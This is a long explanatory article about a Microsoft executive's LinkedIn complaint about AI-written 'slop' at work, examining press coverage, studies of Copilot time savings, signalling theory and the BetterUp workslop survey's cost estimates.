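# The Microsoft executive's complaint about "AI slop" at work, and the loop it describes

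## What Ryan Roslansky wrote and how it was reported

In August 2026 Ryan Roslansky, the Microsoft executive vice president in charge of Office and LinkedIn, complained on LinkedIn about a document someone had sent him. He said that an AI system had clearly written it, and that he found no new thinking in the summary his own AI made of it. He called this "a doom loop". The short post would have drawn little notice from almost anyone else, but Microsoft sells software that both writes and summarises such documents. Windows Central applied the complaint to Microsoft itself in *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"*, and other outlets then covered the story in English and Chinese.

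The AI in this story is a language model, a system that produces text from a written instruction called a prompt. Vendors measure its use, and often bill for it, in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word or part of one. Microsoft has built its AI assistant, Copilot, into Word, Outlook, Teams and other products, where it drafts text for writers and summarises text for readers.

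"AI slop" is low-quality material made with generative AI and passed on with little thought or editing. People first used the term mostly for fake photographs and silly videos on social media. Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp coined a narrower term, "workslop", shortly before Fortune (2025) wrote about it. The word means AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. Roslansky used "AI slop", though his example fits "workslop" better.

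### The post

Roslansky began by writing that AI slop "isn't happening just" on social networks but has also reached "the day to day of work". Social networks were a natural place for him to start, since LinkedIn is one and had recently given its users a way to report posts as slop.

Roslansky then gave an example: "Someone sent me what was clearly an AI generated doc." He didn't say what the document was about, how long it was or how he could tell. He went on: "I read it, realized it was AI, had my AI summarize it". (The technology site Tbreak has "it was all AI", which doesn't change the meaning.) People usually ask for a summary to save themselves the reading, but Roslansky had already read the document. Perhaps he wanted to check whether he had missed an idea, though he didn't explain. He "ended up with nothing that brought new thinking to the idea", so there seems to have been an idea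 already under discussion that the document was supposed to add to.

"This is a doom loop," Roslansky concluded. Economists use the phrase for feedback that makes matters worse on every round, as when weak banks and indebted governments weaken each other. His anecdote does not quite fit that definition, because the exchange stopped with him once the document had been summarised. It would have continued if he had replied with an AI-written document and the sender had asked an AI to summarise it. Presumably he was thinking of many people doing this to one another all day, but he did not say so.

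Roslansky then warned that "if we're not careful", people will end up with "a very expensive way to avoid writing and reading". He did not say whether he meant the expense of the licences and tokens that employers pay for, or the salaries of people who spend their hours passing text back and forth. The two would call for different remedies. In the same sentence he placed this in "an ocean of sameness, genericness", which is a separate worry, because documents could come to resemble one another even if each were competent and somebody read every one.

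He closed by writing "Let's not do that" and proposing that AI instead help people do, learn and create things in ways that build on "our distinct perspectives and unique experiences". As Tbreak pointed out, he did not call for employees to stop using AI. His diagnosis is fairly sharp, but he did not suggest any practice that would have spared him the document, such as a rule about what to send or a question to ask before sending it.

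### The headlines

In Windows Central's headline, Roslansky bemoans "employees", and in the stronger title shown in search results, he "begs employees to stop". Neither version fits the words the article quotes. Roslansky wrote "someone", and he gave no order to staff. The closest he came to an instruction was "Let's not do that", which he addressed to anyone who reads LinkedIn, himself included. In the headline writer's defence, people who work for the head of Office may well take the hint when he grumbles in public about a document, but that falls short of begging them to stop.

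Roslansky referred to the sender only as "someone." The document had something to do with work, since he offered it as an example of slop at work. One of his own employees is the obvious guess, but an executive in his position also hears from colleagues who do not report to him, customers, suppliers, and people who want something. He named no products either, so we don't know whether the sender used Copilot or whether "my AI" was Copilot. A Microsoft employee could have used a Microsoft product to write the document, but the only reason to think so is that it sounds likely.

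If a subordinate sent the document, the story is partly about how people at Microsoft work and what their managers reward, but if an outsider sent it, the story shows nothing about Microsoft's staff.

A Chinese report departed further from Roslansky's remark. On 1 September, the portal 凤凰网 (2026) carried the report, by the technology site IT Home, under the title *微软高管示警：低质量AI冲击日常办公，已形成恶意循环* ("Microsoft executive warns: low-quality AI is hitting everyday office work and has formed a vicious circle"). It attributes to Roslansky the view that generative AI can speed up first drafts and summaries but cannot guarantee accurate facts or sound logic. It then advises companies to make named people responsible for texts, check data sources and have humans review the work. Much of this is sensible, but none of it is in the post as Windows Central and Tbreak quote it, and a reader of the Chinese text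 could easily think that Roslansky had proposed a policy.

A day later, 黑白 (2026) stayed closer to the original in *把AI塞满Windows！微软高管终于反思了* (roughly, "Stuffing Windows full of AI! A Microsoft executive finally reflects") but sharpened it in two places. In this account, Roslansky warns companies that they may spend heavily on AI only to help employees get around thinking, writing and reading. Roslansky wrote only "writing and reading". Adding "thinking" is a fair gloss, since he did complain that the document brought no new thinking, but he did not accuse employees of avoiding thought. The headline also presents the post as a change of heart about Microsoft's products, which Roslansky did not express.

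By October, Roslansky's anecdote was being reported as something the whole industry had discovered. IBTimes UK (2026) ran the headline *Tech Bosses Reportedly Realise AI Budgets Simply Fund Workers Churning Out Work Slop*, which also refers to a "massive" doom loop. But Roslansky is only one boss, he mentioned no budget, and a single document is thin evidence about what workers in general produce.

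In his Windows Central article on Roslansky's document, Jez Corden wrongly treated "model collapse" as the loop that Roslansky "spoke of". Model collapse is the deterioration that researchers have described when developers train language models on text that earlier models produced, and it could happen even if no office worker ever summarised a memo. Roslansky's loop doesn't require this kind of training and could run for years on a model that never trained on its own output.

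The second confusion is easier to fall into because it also involves Microsoft and dates from the late summer of 2026. In mid-September, AV Club reported in *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* on a legal filing by the New York Times that quotes internal Microsoft documents. In the loop described there, AI companies' products take journalists' work, send little back to publishers, and so weaken the supply of journalism that the products depend on. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered the same material in *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*, a headline that someone searching for Roslansky's post could easily mistake for it. The "doom loop" in the filing is unrelated to Roslansky or to office documents.

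### The date and the job

The post's LinkedIn number, 7496622259214659585, indicates that Roslansky published it on Friday 21 August 2026, ten days before Windows Central reported it. Tbreak dates the post to 31 August, but that is the day of the Windows Central report, in which Corden wrote only that Roslansky had posted "recently". LinkedIn assigns the number when it creates the post, so the number is better evidence than a date in a news story. Dividing it by 2^22 and dropping the remainder gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. For this post the result is 1,787,334,027,103, which is about 17:40 Universal Time on 21 August.

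Reports also differed on Roslansky's job. Tbreak wrote that he "runs LinkedIn" and captioned a quotation with the title of LinkedIn chief executive, while Corden correctly called him "former CEO now Microsoft EVP". Roslansky had been chief executive since 2020, but Daniel Shapero, then the chief operating officer, replaced him on 22 April 2026, the date in Business Chief's *How LinkedIn's Newest CEO Plans to Revive Company Growth*. GeekWire reported at the time that Shapero would run LinkedIn day to day and report to Roslansky, who stayed on as the executive vice president over both LinkedIn and Office. In August, therefore, Shapero was running LinkedIn under Roslansky's oversight. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, still described Roslansky as executive vice president over both businesses on 1 October.

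The Office half of the job matters more for the complaint, because it put Roslansky in charge of the programs that a large part of the working world uses to write, send and discuss documents. Fortune (2025) reported in June of that year that Microsoft was putting him in charge of the teams behind Outlook, Word, Excel and the rest of Office. In the spring of 2026 he also took over Teams, the company's chat and meeting program, according to Windows Report's *LinkedIn's Former CEO, Ryan Roslansky, Reportedly Now Heads Microsoft Teams*, which relied on reporting by The Verge.

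Roslansky's responsibility for Copilot is less clear than the coverage suggests. Both Tbreak and 黑白 list it among his products, and GeekWire included Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Office, among the products he took on in 2025. But in March 2026 Microsoft made Jacob Andreou executive vice president for Copilot, reporting directly to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*. Millward lists LinkedIn, Office, Outlook and Teams under Roslansky, but not Copilot. Nadella credited Roslansky's team with adding capabilities to Copilot. The safest description is that Roslansky ran the programs that contain Copilot, while another executive held the Copilot title.

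### First reactions

Hundreds of people commented on the post. Some shared the complaint, and others answered that companies are still learning how to use AI tools. These comments are weak evidence of how common the problem is, since people wrote them under their own names on a powerful executive's post. Corden noticed that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, liked the post, which suggests that nobody at the top of the company saw it as rebellion.

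Corden called the post an "oddly oblivious self-own" and wrote that since Microsoft had "unleashed this mess", it should perhaps take some responsibility. His argument has more merit than its scornful tone suggests. Microsoft had already drawn scorn after Nadella published a post at the end of 2025 arguing that the debate about AI should move past "slop". Social media users replied by calling the company "Microslop", as The Daily Dot recounted in *"Microslop" memes take over social media after Microsoft CEO pushes back*. Eight months later, Roslansky, one of Nadella's executive vice presidents, used the word in earnest about something he had received.

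Roslansky's observation was not new, and it made headlines because of where he worked. On 18 August, three days before he posted, Yoskovitz (2026) described much the same sequence in *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*. Someone feeds a pile of analysis into a model and gets 22 pages, which the recipient either skims or asks another AI to summarize, and the two people "exchange the illusion of work". Yoskovitz added that even then this was not a new observation. In the same month, a user on X posted "AI;DR", for "AI; didn't read", a play on "too long; didn't read". The post got more than 16,000 likes, according to Kitson (2026) in *The fight against AI workslop*.

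Neither he nor Microsoft appears to have answered the criticism in public, and the Windows Central article carries no comment from either. At the start of October, Roslansky announced that he would leave Microsoft at the end of the year, after nearly 18 years at LinkedIn and its parent, and would advise Nadella until then. He said the next phase of the job needed someone "full time, every day" in Redmond, the city near Seattle where Microsoft is based, while his family's life was in the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither Roslansky nor Nadella connects the departure with the post in the farewell messages that Millward quotes.

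## What AI saves the person who writes the document

Whoever sent Roslansky the document presumably let an AI write it because that was quicker. Researchers have found that people do save time this way, though the evidence is better for email than for documents. As a side effect, recipients can no longer treat a polished document as decent evidence that its sender worked on it.

### From prompt to document

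Suppose a manager wants to propose moving her department's annual planning from December to October. She opens Copilot in Word and types a prompt of a sentence or two. An ordinary chatbot would have little to work with beyond that prompt and its training. Copilot also draws on the company's files, emails and meeting transcripts and on material from the web, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how people use Copilot. The software searches for passages that seem relevant to the request and passes them to its language model with the prompt.

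The model then writes the proposal one token at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the prompt, the retrieved passages and the text so far. After the heading "Benefits", it will very likely list benefits, whether or not anyone has thought about what they would be. Within a minute or so, the manager has two tidy pages that end in a recommendation.

Anything in those pages that is specific to her department came from the prompt or the files. If the recipient already knows the files, the manager contributes only the prompt and her later edits. A good model may still connect known facts in a way that nobody at the company had thought of, so the document may still be useful. But somebody has to check whether the connection is sound, and if the manager doesn't read her own proposal closely, the recipient has to do it.

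Editing is the one step she can skip. Little data exists on how long office workers spend on it, but *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured it for job applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter from the job description and the worker's profile. Workers sent more than 75% of these letters within a minute of pressing the button, and about 5% after five minutes or more. People who had written better-tailored letters before the button existed spent longer editing.

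The extra editing time may have helped workers get job offers. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. But workers may take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the increase. Most documents sent to an executive vice president also matter more to the sender than a bid for a small freelance job, so the one-minute figure probably understates the effort people put into office documents.

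Most people who open Copilot's chat don't ask it to write something from nothing. Counts and colleagues classified 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, and almost a quarter of them asked for edits to a text. Requests to generate content, help with programming or reason through an analysis together made up about 20%. This suggests that many users already have some text when they turn to Copilot, although some of it may be an earlier AI draft. The figures also leave out the Copilot functions that people use directly on the page in Word and Outlook.

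### Trials of time saved

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest trial of Copilot, which Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited 7,137 workers, and a randomly chosen group of them received Copilot for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in its programs, but the researchers couldn't see what people wrote.

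Many workers who received Copilot hardly used it. The researchers therefore estimated both the average effect of receiving it and the effect on people who became regular users because they received it. Regular users were those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
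| Time in Word per week | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours (not significant) | +0.2 hours (not significant) |
| Start to finish, documents with several contributors | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |
| Start to finish, documents with one contributor | 158 hours | +0.6 hours (not significant) | +1.1 hours (not significant) |
| Documents finished per week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

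Regular users cut their email time by 31%, a saving that appeared in the first month and lasted. The results for documents are much weaker. Start-to-finish times include nights and weekends, so finishing a document three days sooner does not mean three days less work. Dillon and colleagues found no saving for documents that one person wrote alone, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a saving of nearly a fifth.

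It is also hard to tell how much of the email saving came from writing, because the measure combines reading and writing time, and Copilot summarises threads as well as drafting replies. Regular users answered about as many threads as before. Some of the 3.6 hours they saved could be reading time, which in Roslansky's anecdote would be a saving for the recipient.

The trial probably understates the saving AI would bring today, for two reasons. Copilot ran on much weaker models in 2023 and 2024 than the current ones. The companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) also points out that most of the workers could already use other tools such as ChatGPT, so the trial compared Copilot with whatever AI people already had, which for some was none. However, the firms had volunteered to be early adopters and may have picked keen workers, which could make the saving look larger.

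Laboratory experiments had suggested larger savings. Noy and Zhang ran the best-known early one in 2023, giving some of 444 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT shortened the work in that experiment by 0.83 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) and raised quality by 0.45. Unlike people in a laboratory, who are given one task that suits the tool, office workers have to find out for themselves which parts of their job it suits.

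A newer experiment by Cruces and colleagues bears more directly on Roslansky's complaint, though it focused mainly on quality. In late 2025, they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information about a business problem. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Being randomly assigned an AI assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more.

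Afterwards everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI, including one about its root cause. Participants who had leaned heavily on the assistant had written strong replies to the boss whether or not they had put in much effort themselves, but only the heavy users who had also worked at the task did substantially better in the follow-up. A boss who saw only the replies would therefore have had trouble telling who understood the problem. Participants chose how hard to work, so this comparison is weaker than the randomized one. AI users as a whole did no worse than the others in the follow-up, which is some evidence that the assistant didn't stop people from understanding the problem.

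The low-effort replies in that experiment scored well, so they weren't slop. The participants had all the relevant facts in front of them and could give them to the assistant. In an office, the deciding fact is often something the sender knows but has never written down, and a sender who doesn't stop to think may not realise it is missing.

Survey estimates from 2026 are more modest than the experimental ones. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) lists drafting documents among the tasks with the largest savings, but the average saving across 156 tasks was only 1.9%. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), scientific and administrative staff rated Copilot favourably for speed and workload, but these ratings don't measure hours saved. Workers may also fill the time they save. Fortune (2026) cited research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which employees who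 became more efficient took on more work and spent their natural breaks writing prompts. The same article reported that time spent on email had doubled, the opposite of what Dillon and colleagues found, though without a randomised comparison it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to AI.

None of these studies measured how much work the writing made for its recipients. If a sender saves half an hour on a document and ten people each need three more minutes to understand it, the company has saved no time. The Microsoft trial would have missed this extra work, even though many recipients were probably in the trial. Workers with and without Copilot were in the same firms and received email from the same colleagues, so if AI had made that email longer or vaguer, both groups would have had more work and comparing them would not have revealed it. The median worker also had only one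 close colleague with Copilot, so few workers could have had the kind of exchange Roslansky described, with AI at both ends.

### What a polished document used to show

Recipients have always had to decide how much attention a document deserves before they know what is in it, and polish helped them decide. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using education as a signal to employers. Applied to documents, it needs three quantities. Let *b* be what a sender gains if the recipient takes the document seriously. Let *c* be the cost of a polished document to a careful sender, who has already thought the matter through, and *C* the cost to a careless one, who has not. The careful sender will write the document if *c* is less than *b*, and the careless sender will not bother if *C* is more than *b*. Polish therefore separates the two when

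*c* < *b* < *C*.

Suppose a sender will spend up to three hours to be taken seriously. Someone who has thought about the planning calendar can write a polished proposal in one hour. Someone who hasn't would need a full day, most of it spent on the thinking. Only the first will send one, so the recipient can infer from the polish that the sender has thought about the subject. If an AI can produce the same two pages for either of them in five minutes, both will send the proposal. If half of all potential senders haven't done the thinking, half of the polished proposals will now come from them.

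Cheap writing does not ruin the signal by itself. If AI had cut the careful sender's cost to five minutes and the careless sender's only to four hours, polish would have gone on working, and everyone would have been better off. The trouble is that AI saves the most effort for the person who had done the least thinking. (Polish was never a perfect guide, of course. People padded reports and borrowed templates long before language models, and executives had assistants to write for them.)

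The argument helps explain why slop is so irritating. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), a short theoretical paper, lists three features that typical slop shares. The first is superficial competence, as in a work memo with good grammar and little substance. The second is asymmetric effort, meaning that the item took far less effort to make than it would have taken without AI. This comparison is the one that matters for polish as a signal, because recipients learned what polish meant when it still took work. People sometimes use a similar phrase for a different imbalance, in which the sender spends a minute and the recipient spends twenty. The third feature, mass producibility, fits social media videos better than it fits a document that someone sent to Ryan Roslansky.

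Kommers and colleagues think slop has some value because it meets demands that human writers can't meet at a reasonable cost. One of their examples is employees who produce banal deliverables without believing the work matters. That seems right for some office documents. An AI might as well fill in a required form that nobody will use. The argument doesn't apply to a document that is supposed to add to an idea under discussion, because the recipient needs somebody to have thought about the idea.

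### A test on job applications

The best test of the signalling argument comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for some 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the application. They measured the signal by having a language model score out of 18 how well each application fitted the job, with extra weight on signs that the worker had read the post and understood the task. Applications copied almost entirely from the worker's earlier ones lost the points for tailoring.

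Before ChatGPT, the scores fit Spence's theory. Workers who spent longer on an application got higher scores, and those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this, since scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250.

After ChatGPT's release, an application's score no longer reflected the effort behind it. Applications written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for all applications in the earlier period, and the AI-written applications completed fastest tended to score highest. A better score was now worth only about $15 to a worker, and it no longer predicted whether the job would go well. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but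 employers could no longer judge that effort from the score.

Galdin and Silbert found that application scores varied more than before, so sameness does not explain why employers stopped caring. Employers could still tell a better application from a worse one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Making AI documents more varied would not solve this problem, which is separate from the "ocean of sameness" that Roslansky warned about.

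Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers in the simulation hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures estimate the effect of losing that information completely, while the observed loss was only partial.

Cui and colleagues studied the same marketplace with a cruder measure, the overlap in keywords between the letter and the job post, and found much the same thing. After the site introduced its AI button, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. The drop was 70% for letters written with the button and 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the button may have used other AI tools, but those who still wrote every word themselves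 also got less credit for tailoring their letters, because employers couldn't reliably tell the difference.

Employers adapted by giving more weight to workers' track records. Overall hiring rates, job completion rates and wages stayed the same. These steady totals don't necessarily contradict the simulation, because they can hide a change in who gets the work. Even in the simulation, employers as a group came out slightly ahead, and able workers who could no longer show their ability bore most of the loss.

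This may carry over only partly to an office, where colleagues usually know one another. In Galdin and Silbert's data, more than 99.9% of the applications came from workers who had never worked with the employer before. A recipient who has read ten good proposals from the same person doesn't need polish as evidence that the eleventh is good. The signal matters most when the sender is new, junior or from another department, so those senders lose the most when it fails. An office document also usually contains more than an application that took a minute or two to write, so a recipient can judge it on its merits by reading it closely, though the signal used to help people avoid that work.

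### Putting the signs of effort back

Some workers have noticed that smooth prose now counts against them, so they make theirs rougher. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) describe the practice in *The Fabricated Front*, which draws on 1,250 interviews about AI at work that the AI company Anthropic collected and published. An AI conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from the sciences.

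Van Nuenen and colleagues had a language model sort the transcripts by what AI use might hide from other people: whose voice a text is in, who can answer for its content, or a worker's uncertainty, inattention or lack of effort. The model also recorded whether workers went along with the hiding or resisted it. Two people checked 50 of the transcripts and agreed with the model on roughly 85% of the judgments about whether, and how clearly, each kind of hiding came up.

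Workers were much more reluctant to let AI hide their voice than to let it hide how little they had done. The researchers counted 464 cases of people letting AI obscure their voice or accountability and 344 of people resisting. For uncertainty, attention and effort, the counts were 822 and 50. Van Nuenen and colleagues think this is partly because people get caught when AI obscures their voice or accountability. Coworkers notice prose that doesn't sound like its sender, and some clients run detection software, but nothing detects missing effort. One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer, and used the rest of the day for a long weekend.

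The counts are rough because the participants came from crowdwork websites and described their own behaviour to a chatbot, and the model counted some people who only mentioned a use of AI that could hide something. The counts do show that the practice exists and that many people see little wrong with it, but they can't show how common it is in offices generally.

One interviewee edits AI-written reports before they go to colleagues, taking out filler and replacing words that don't sound natural. The worker may also make a deliberate error in grammar, "just so that my colleagues know I'm human", and says this is partly out of kindness, because text that is always perfect raises expectations and can make other people feel inadequate. The error is useless as a signal of care, since even a careless sender can add one in a second, but nobody can take the filler out of a report without reading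 it. The colleagues are being misled about who wrote these reports, but they are probably getting something better than Roslansky got.

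## What AI-written documents cost the people who receive them

The AI-written document may have taken Roslansky ten minutes. In the best-known survey on the subject, recipients said they spent nearly two hours on each such case. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, and a colleague's bad document would probably have taken most of that time even without AI. But a few extra minutes per person can matter when many people read a document.

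### The workslop survey

In August and September 2025, researchers from BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in Harvard Business Review, and much of the later writing about workslop draws on that article.

The researchers described workslop to respondents without naming it, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*. *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, a critical blog post by Collins (2025), reprints the question. Respondents estimated how much of the work they had received from colleagues in the past month was content "that you believe is AI-generated" and that looks as if it completes a task but is "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort".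 Documents, slide decks, emails and code all counted.

This wording is broader than the researchers' definition of workslop. Because of the "and/or", a useful document counts if it seemed lazy. Respondents also had to guess whether AI was involved, so they may have counted some padded reports that a human wrote and missed AI text that the sender had deliberately made less polished.

Forty percent of respondents said they had received such work in the past month. On average, it made up 15.4% of the work people received, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, a summary for employers. Each case took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

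The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If someone receives 100 emails, documents and slide decks from colleagues in a month and 15.4% are workslop, that is about 15 pieces. At nearly two hours each, they would take about 30 hours, or most of a working week. Respondents probably estimated the share from everything in their inbox, but the time from a few especially bad cases they remembered.

Most of the workslop respondents described came from people they worked with closely. The Decoder reports that 40% passed between peers, while Fortune (2025) says "just under half". Another 18% went from staff to their managers, which would be Roslansky's case if a subordinate sent him the document, and 16% went from managers to staff. These last two shares are similar, but there are fewer managers than people they manage, so a typical manager probably gets more workslop from staff than a typical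 employee gets from managers. In some accounts MacLellan (2025) collected for Fortune, managers had redone their direct reports' AI work or sent it back.

Receiving workslop annoyed 53% of people, confused 38% and offended 22%. Many also thought less of the sender:

| Recipients' view of the sender | Share |
|---|---|
| Less creative | 54% |
| Less capable | 50% |
| Less reliable | 49% |
| Less trustworthy | 42% |
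| Less intelligent | 37% |
| Would rather not work with them again | 32% |

The researchers had asked people to think of work that was unhelpful, poor or lazy, so negative judgments were to be expected. The results would be more informative alongside reactions to bad reports that colleagues wrote unaided, which might have done the same damage. Still, a third of recipients not wanting to work with someone again is a serious consequence for one document, and the sender may never hear about it.

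Estimates of how many people send poor AI content at work vary widely. Axios reported that 18% of people who used AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. BetterUp's summary says that 53% of employees admit to sending workslop "at least some of the time". That matches the abstract of a later academic paper, *Workslop*, which reports that 52.7% had sent "some amount". BetterUp and *Workslop* use a lower threshold, which probably explains much of the gap.

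That paper describes a representative survey of 962 full-time American desk workers, 38% of whom had received workslop from colleagues. The researchers may have dropped some of the original 1,150 responses, or they may have surveyed new people. Either way, the difference between 38% and 40% is small enough to be due to chance, since a sample of 962 has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

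The paper's figure of 3.4 hours is the average time a recipient loses in a month, including time spent reading, discussing, revising and redoing the work. The original figure of 1 hour and 56 minutes is for a single case. If both figures are right, the average recipient dealt with between one and two cases a month (3.4 divided by 1.93 is about 1.8). Averaged over all desk workers, including the 62% who had received none, the loss is about 78 minutes a month.

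More people in this survey admitted sending workslop (52.7%) than said they had received any (38%). Some senders may have been counting work they sent long ago or to people outside the company. A simpler possible explanation is that recipients often don't notice workslop. If so, the surveys undercount the time people spend puzzling over it, because they mistake some of it for bad human writing.

### The $9 million estimate

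BetterUp turned the survey answers into a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee, and then into an annual bill for a company of 10,000 people. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share affected as 41%, slightly above the rounded figure in most reports. The sum is then

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 0.41 ≈ $9.15 million a year.

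With 40% it comes to $8.9 million. The arithmetic is fine, but almost everything that goes into it comes from respondents' memories or guesses:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $186 a month | Time that respondents remembered spending, priced at the salaries they reported |
| 41% affected | Respondents' memory of the past month, and their belief that AI had produced the work |
| 12 months | An assumption that every month resembles late summer 2025 |
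| 10,000 employees | A made-up company |

The $186 is often misquoted as the monthly cost for every employee. The Decoder calls it a tax on every employee, and even BetterUp's campaign page, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, labels it a "monthly cost per employee". If that were true, the company's annual bill would be $22.3 million. The average cost across the whole staff is about $76 per employee per month.

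It is unclear how many hours the $186 covers. Collins writes that respondents reported the time they had spent on workslop over the past month, whereas BetterUp and Axios present the 1 hour and 56 minutes as the time per incident. If it were the monthly total, $186 would imply pay of about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year, which is far too high for an average desk worker. Dividing $186 by the later paper's 3.4 hours gives about $55 an hour, or $114,000 a year, which is still high but much more plausible. BetterUp's reading is therefore probably right.

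The $9 million also amounts to only roughly 0.8% of the company's paid time. A full-time employee works about 173 hours a month, so an affected employee who loses 3.4 hours loses 2%, and only about four in ten employees are affected. The loss is worth avoiding, but it hardly justifies the Harvard Business Review headline about destroying productivity.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in making the cost of workslop look large. It sells coaching and a "Human Transformation Platform", and its summary for employers moves directly from that cost to the product. In the summary, BetterUp blames a lack of trust and the wrong attitude to AI, and says that trust and the right attitude "can be developed" but don't come from a better AI tool. This doesn't make the survey wrong, and Stanford's involvement gives it some credibility. But a company that sells a remedy will tend to choose the most alarming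 of several defensible figures, and BetterUp called the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover.

### Would the work have been bad anyway?

Collins's main objection is that the estimate doesn't compare AI-written documents with what the same colleagues would have sent without AI. People sent each other bad documents long before AI, and he says he would "certainly clock more than two hours per month" fixing those. He suspects that people who use AI to produce slop would have produced slop anyway, and that the AI version might even be better.

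This objection holds. BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher told Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, that each case takes "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". That is about a sixth of 1 hour and 56 minutes. If only the extra time is counted, the estimated cost of AI to the company of 10,000 falls from $9.15 million to about $1.6 million. The 20-minute figure is presumably based on guesses too, since respondents would have had to imagine a document that nobody wrote.

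But $1.6 million could be too low, because it assumes that without AI, a person would have written a bad document in place of every piece of workslop. A careless colleague who would have needed a day to write a report might not have written one, and the recipient would have lost no time. For documents like these, the whole 1 hour and 56 minutes is extra time. We can't tell from this survey how many there are, so the true figure for extra time is probably between the two estimates, if the respondents' memories are accurate.

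Collins also complains that the researchers counted the bad AI work people noticed and ignored the good AI work they benefited from. He suggests asking respondents whether they had received helpful AI-generated work and how much time AI had saved them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that workslop is destroying productivity, which is about the net effect. It is a weaker objection to the claim that recipients lose time to other people's carelessness, because the time a sender saves doesn't reduce the time the recipient loses.

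Collins's remaining complaint is that some people answered carelessly. About 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more creative, capable, reliable, trustworthy and intelligent, which he takes as a sign of "some survey respondent slop". He may well be right, but this makes little difference to the estimate of how common workslop is. Even if a tenth of the sample had clicked at random and all of them had ended up among the recipients, a third of the remaining respondents would still have received workslop. Careless answers could distort the average time more, because a few absurdly large numbers could raise it a lot, so a median would have been safer.

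Collins could have objected to the survey's reliance on memory. People often place an irritating event in the past month when it happened earlier, which would push up the 40%. They also forget documents they glanced at and deleted in 30 seconds, which would push up the average time. People can also badly misjudge how long a task took them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster. The survey's estimate of 1 hour and 56 minutes could therefore be far off.

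The survey is decent evidence that many desk workers receive AI documents they find useless and think less of their colleagues as a result. It is weak evidence of how many hours these documents waste, and even weaker evidence of how much money they cost.

### When the writer's saving is a saving for the firm

Whether a firm gains time from an AI-written document depends on three quantities. Let *W* be the minutes that the writer saves, *n* the number of readers, and *r* the extra minutes that each reader needs compared with the document they would otherwise have received. The firm comes out ahead only when

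*W* > *n* × *r*.

Suppose the manager who wants to move annual planning from December to October could write the proposal herself in an hour, but an AI drafts it in five minutes, so *W* is 55. She sends it to eight department heads. The draft doesn't mention which deadlines would move, so each of them spends ten extra minutes looking for the answer and then working it out. Together they lose 80 minutes, which leaves the firm 25 minutes worse off even after counting the 55 the manager saved.

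Now suppose she spends 15 minutes editing the draft and adding the deadlines, which reduces her saving to 40 minutes. If each reader now needs only two extra minutes, the group loses 16 minutes and the firm gains 24. The editing leaves the firm 49 minutes better off than the unedited draft did, but to the manager it looks like a loss of 15 minutes.

With no editing, the break-even point is just under seven extra minutes per reader for eight readers, and 55 minutes for one. A document sent only to Roslansky could therefore easily have saved time overall, even if it annoyed him.

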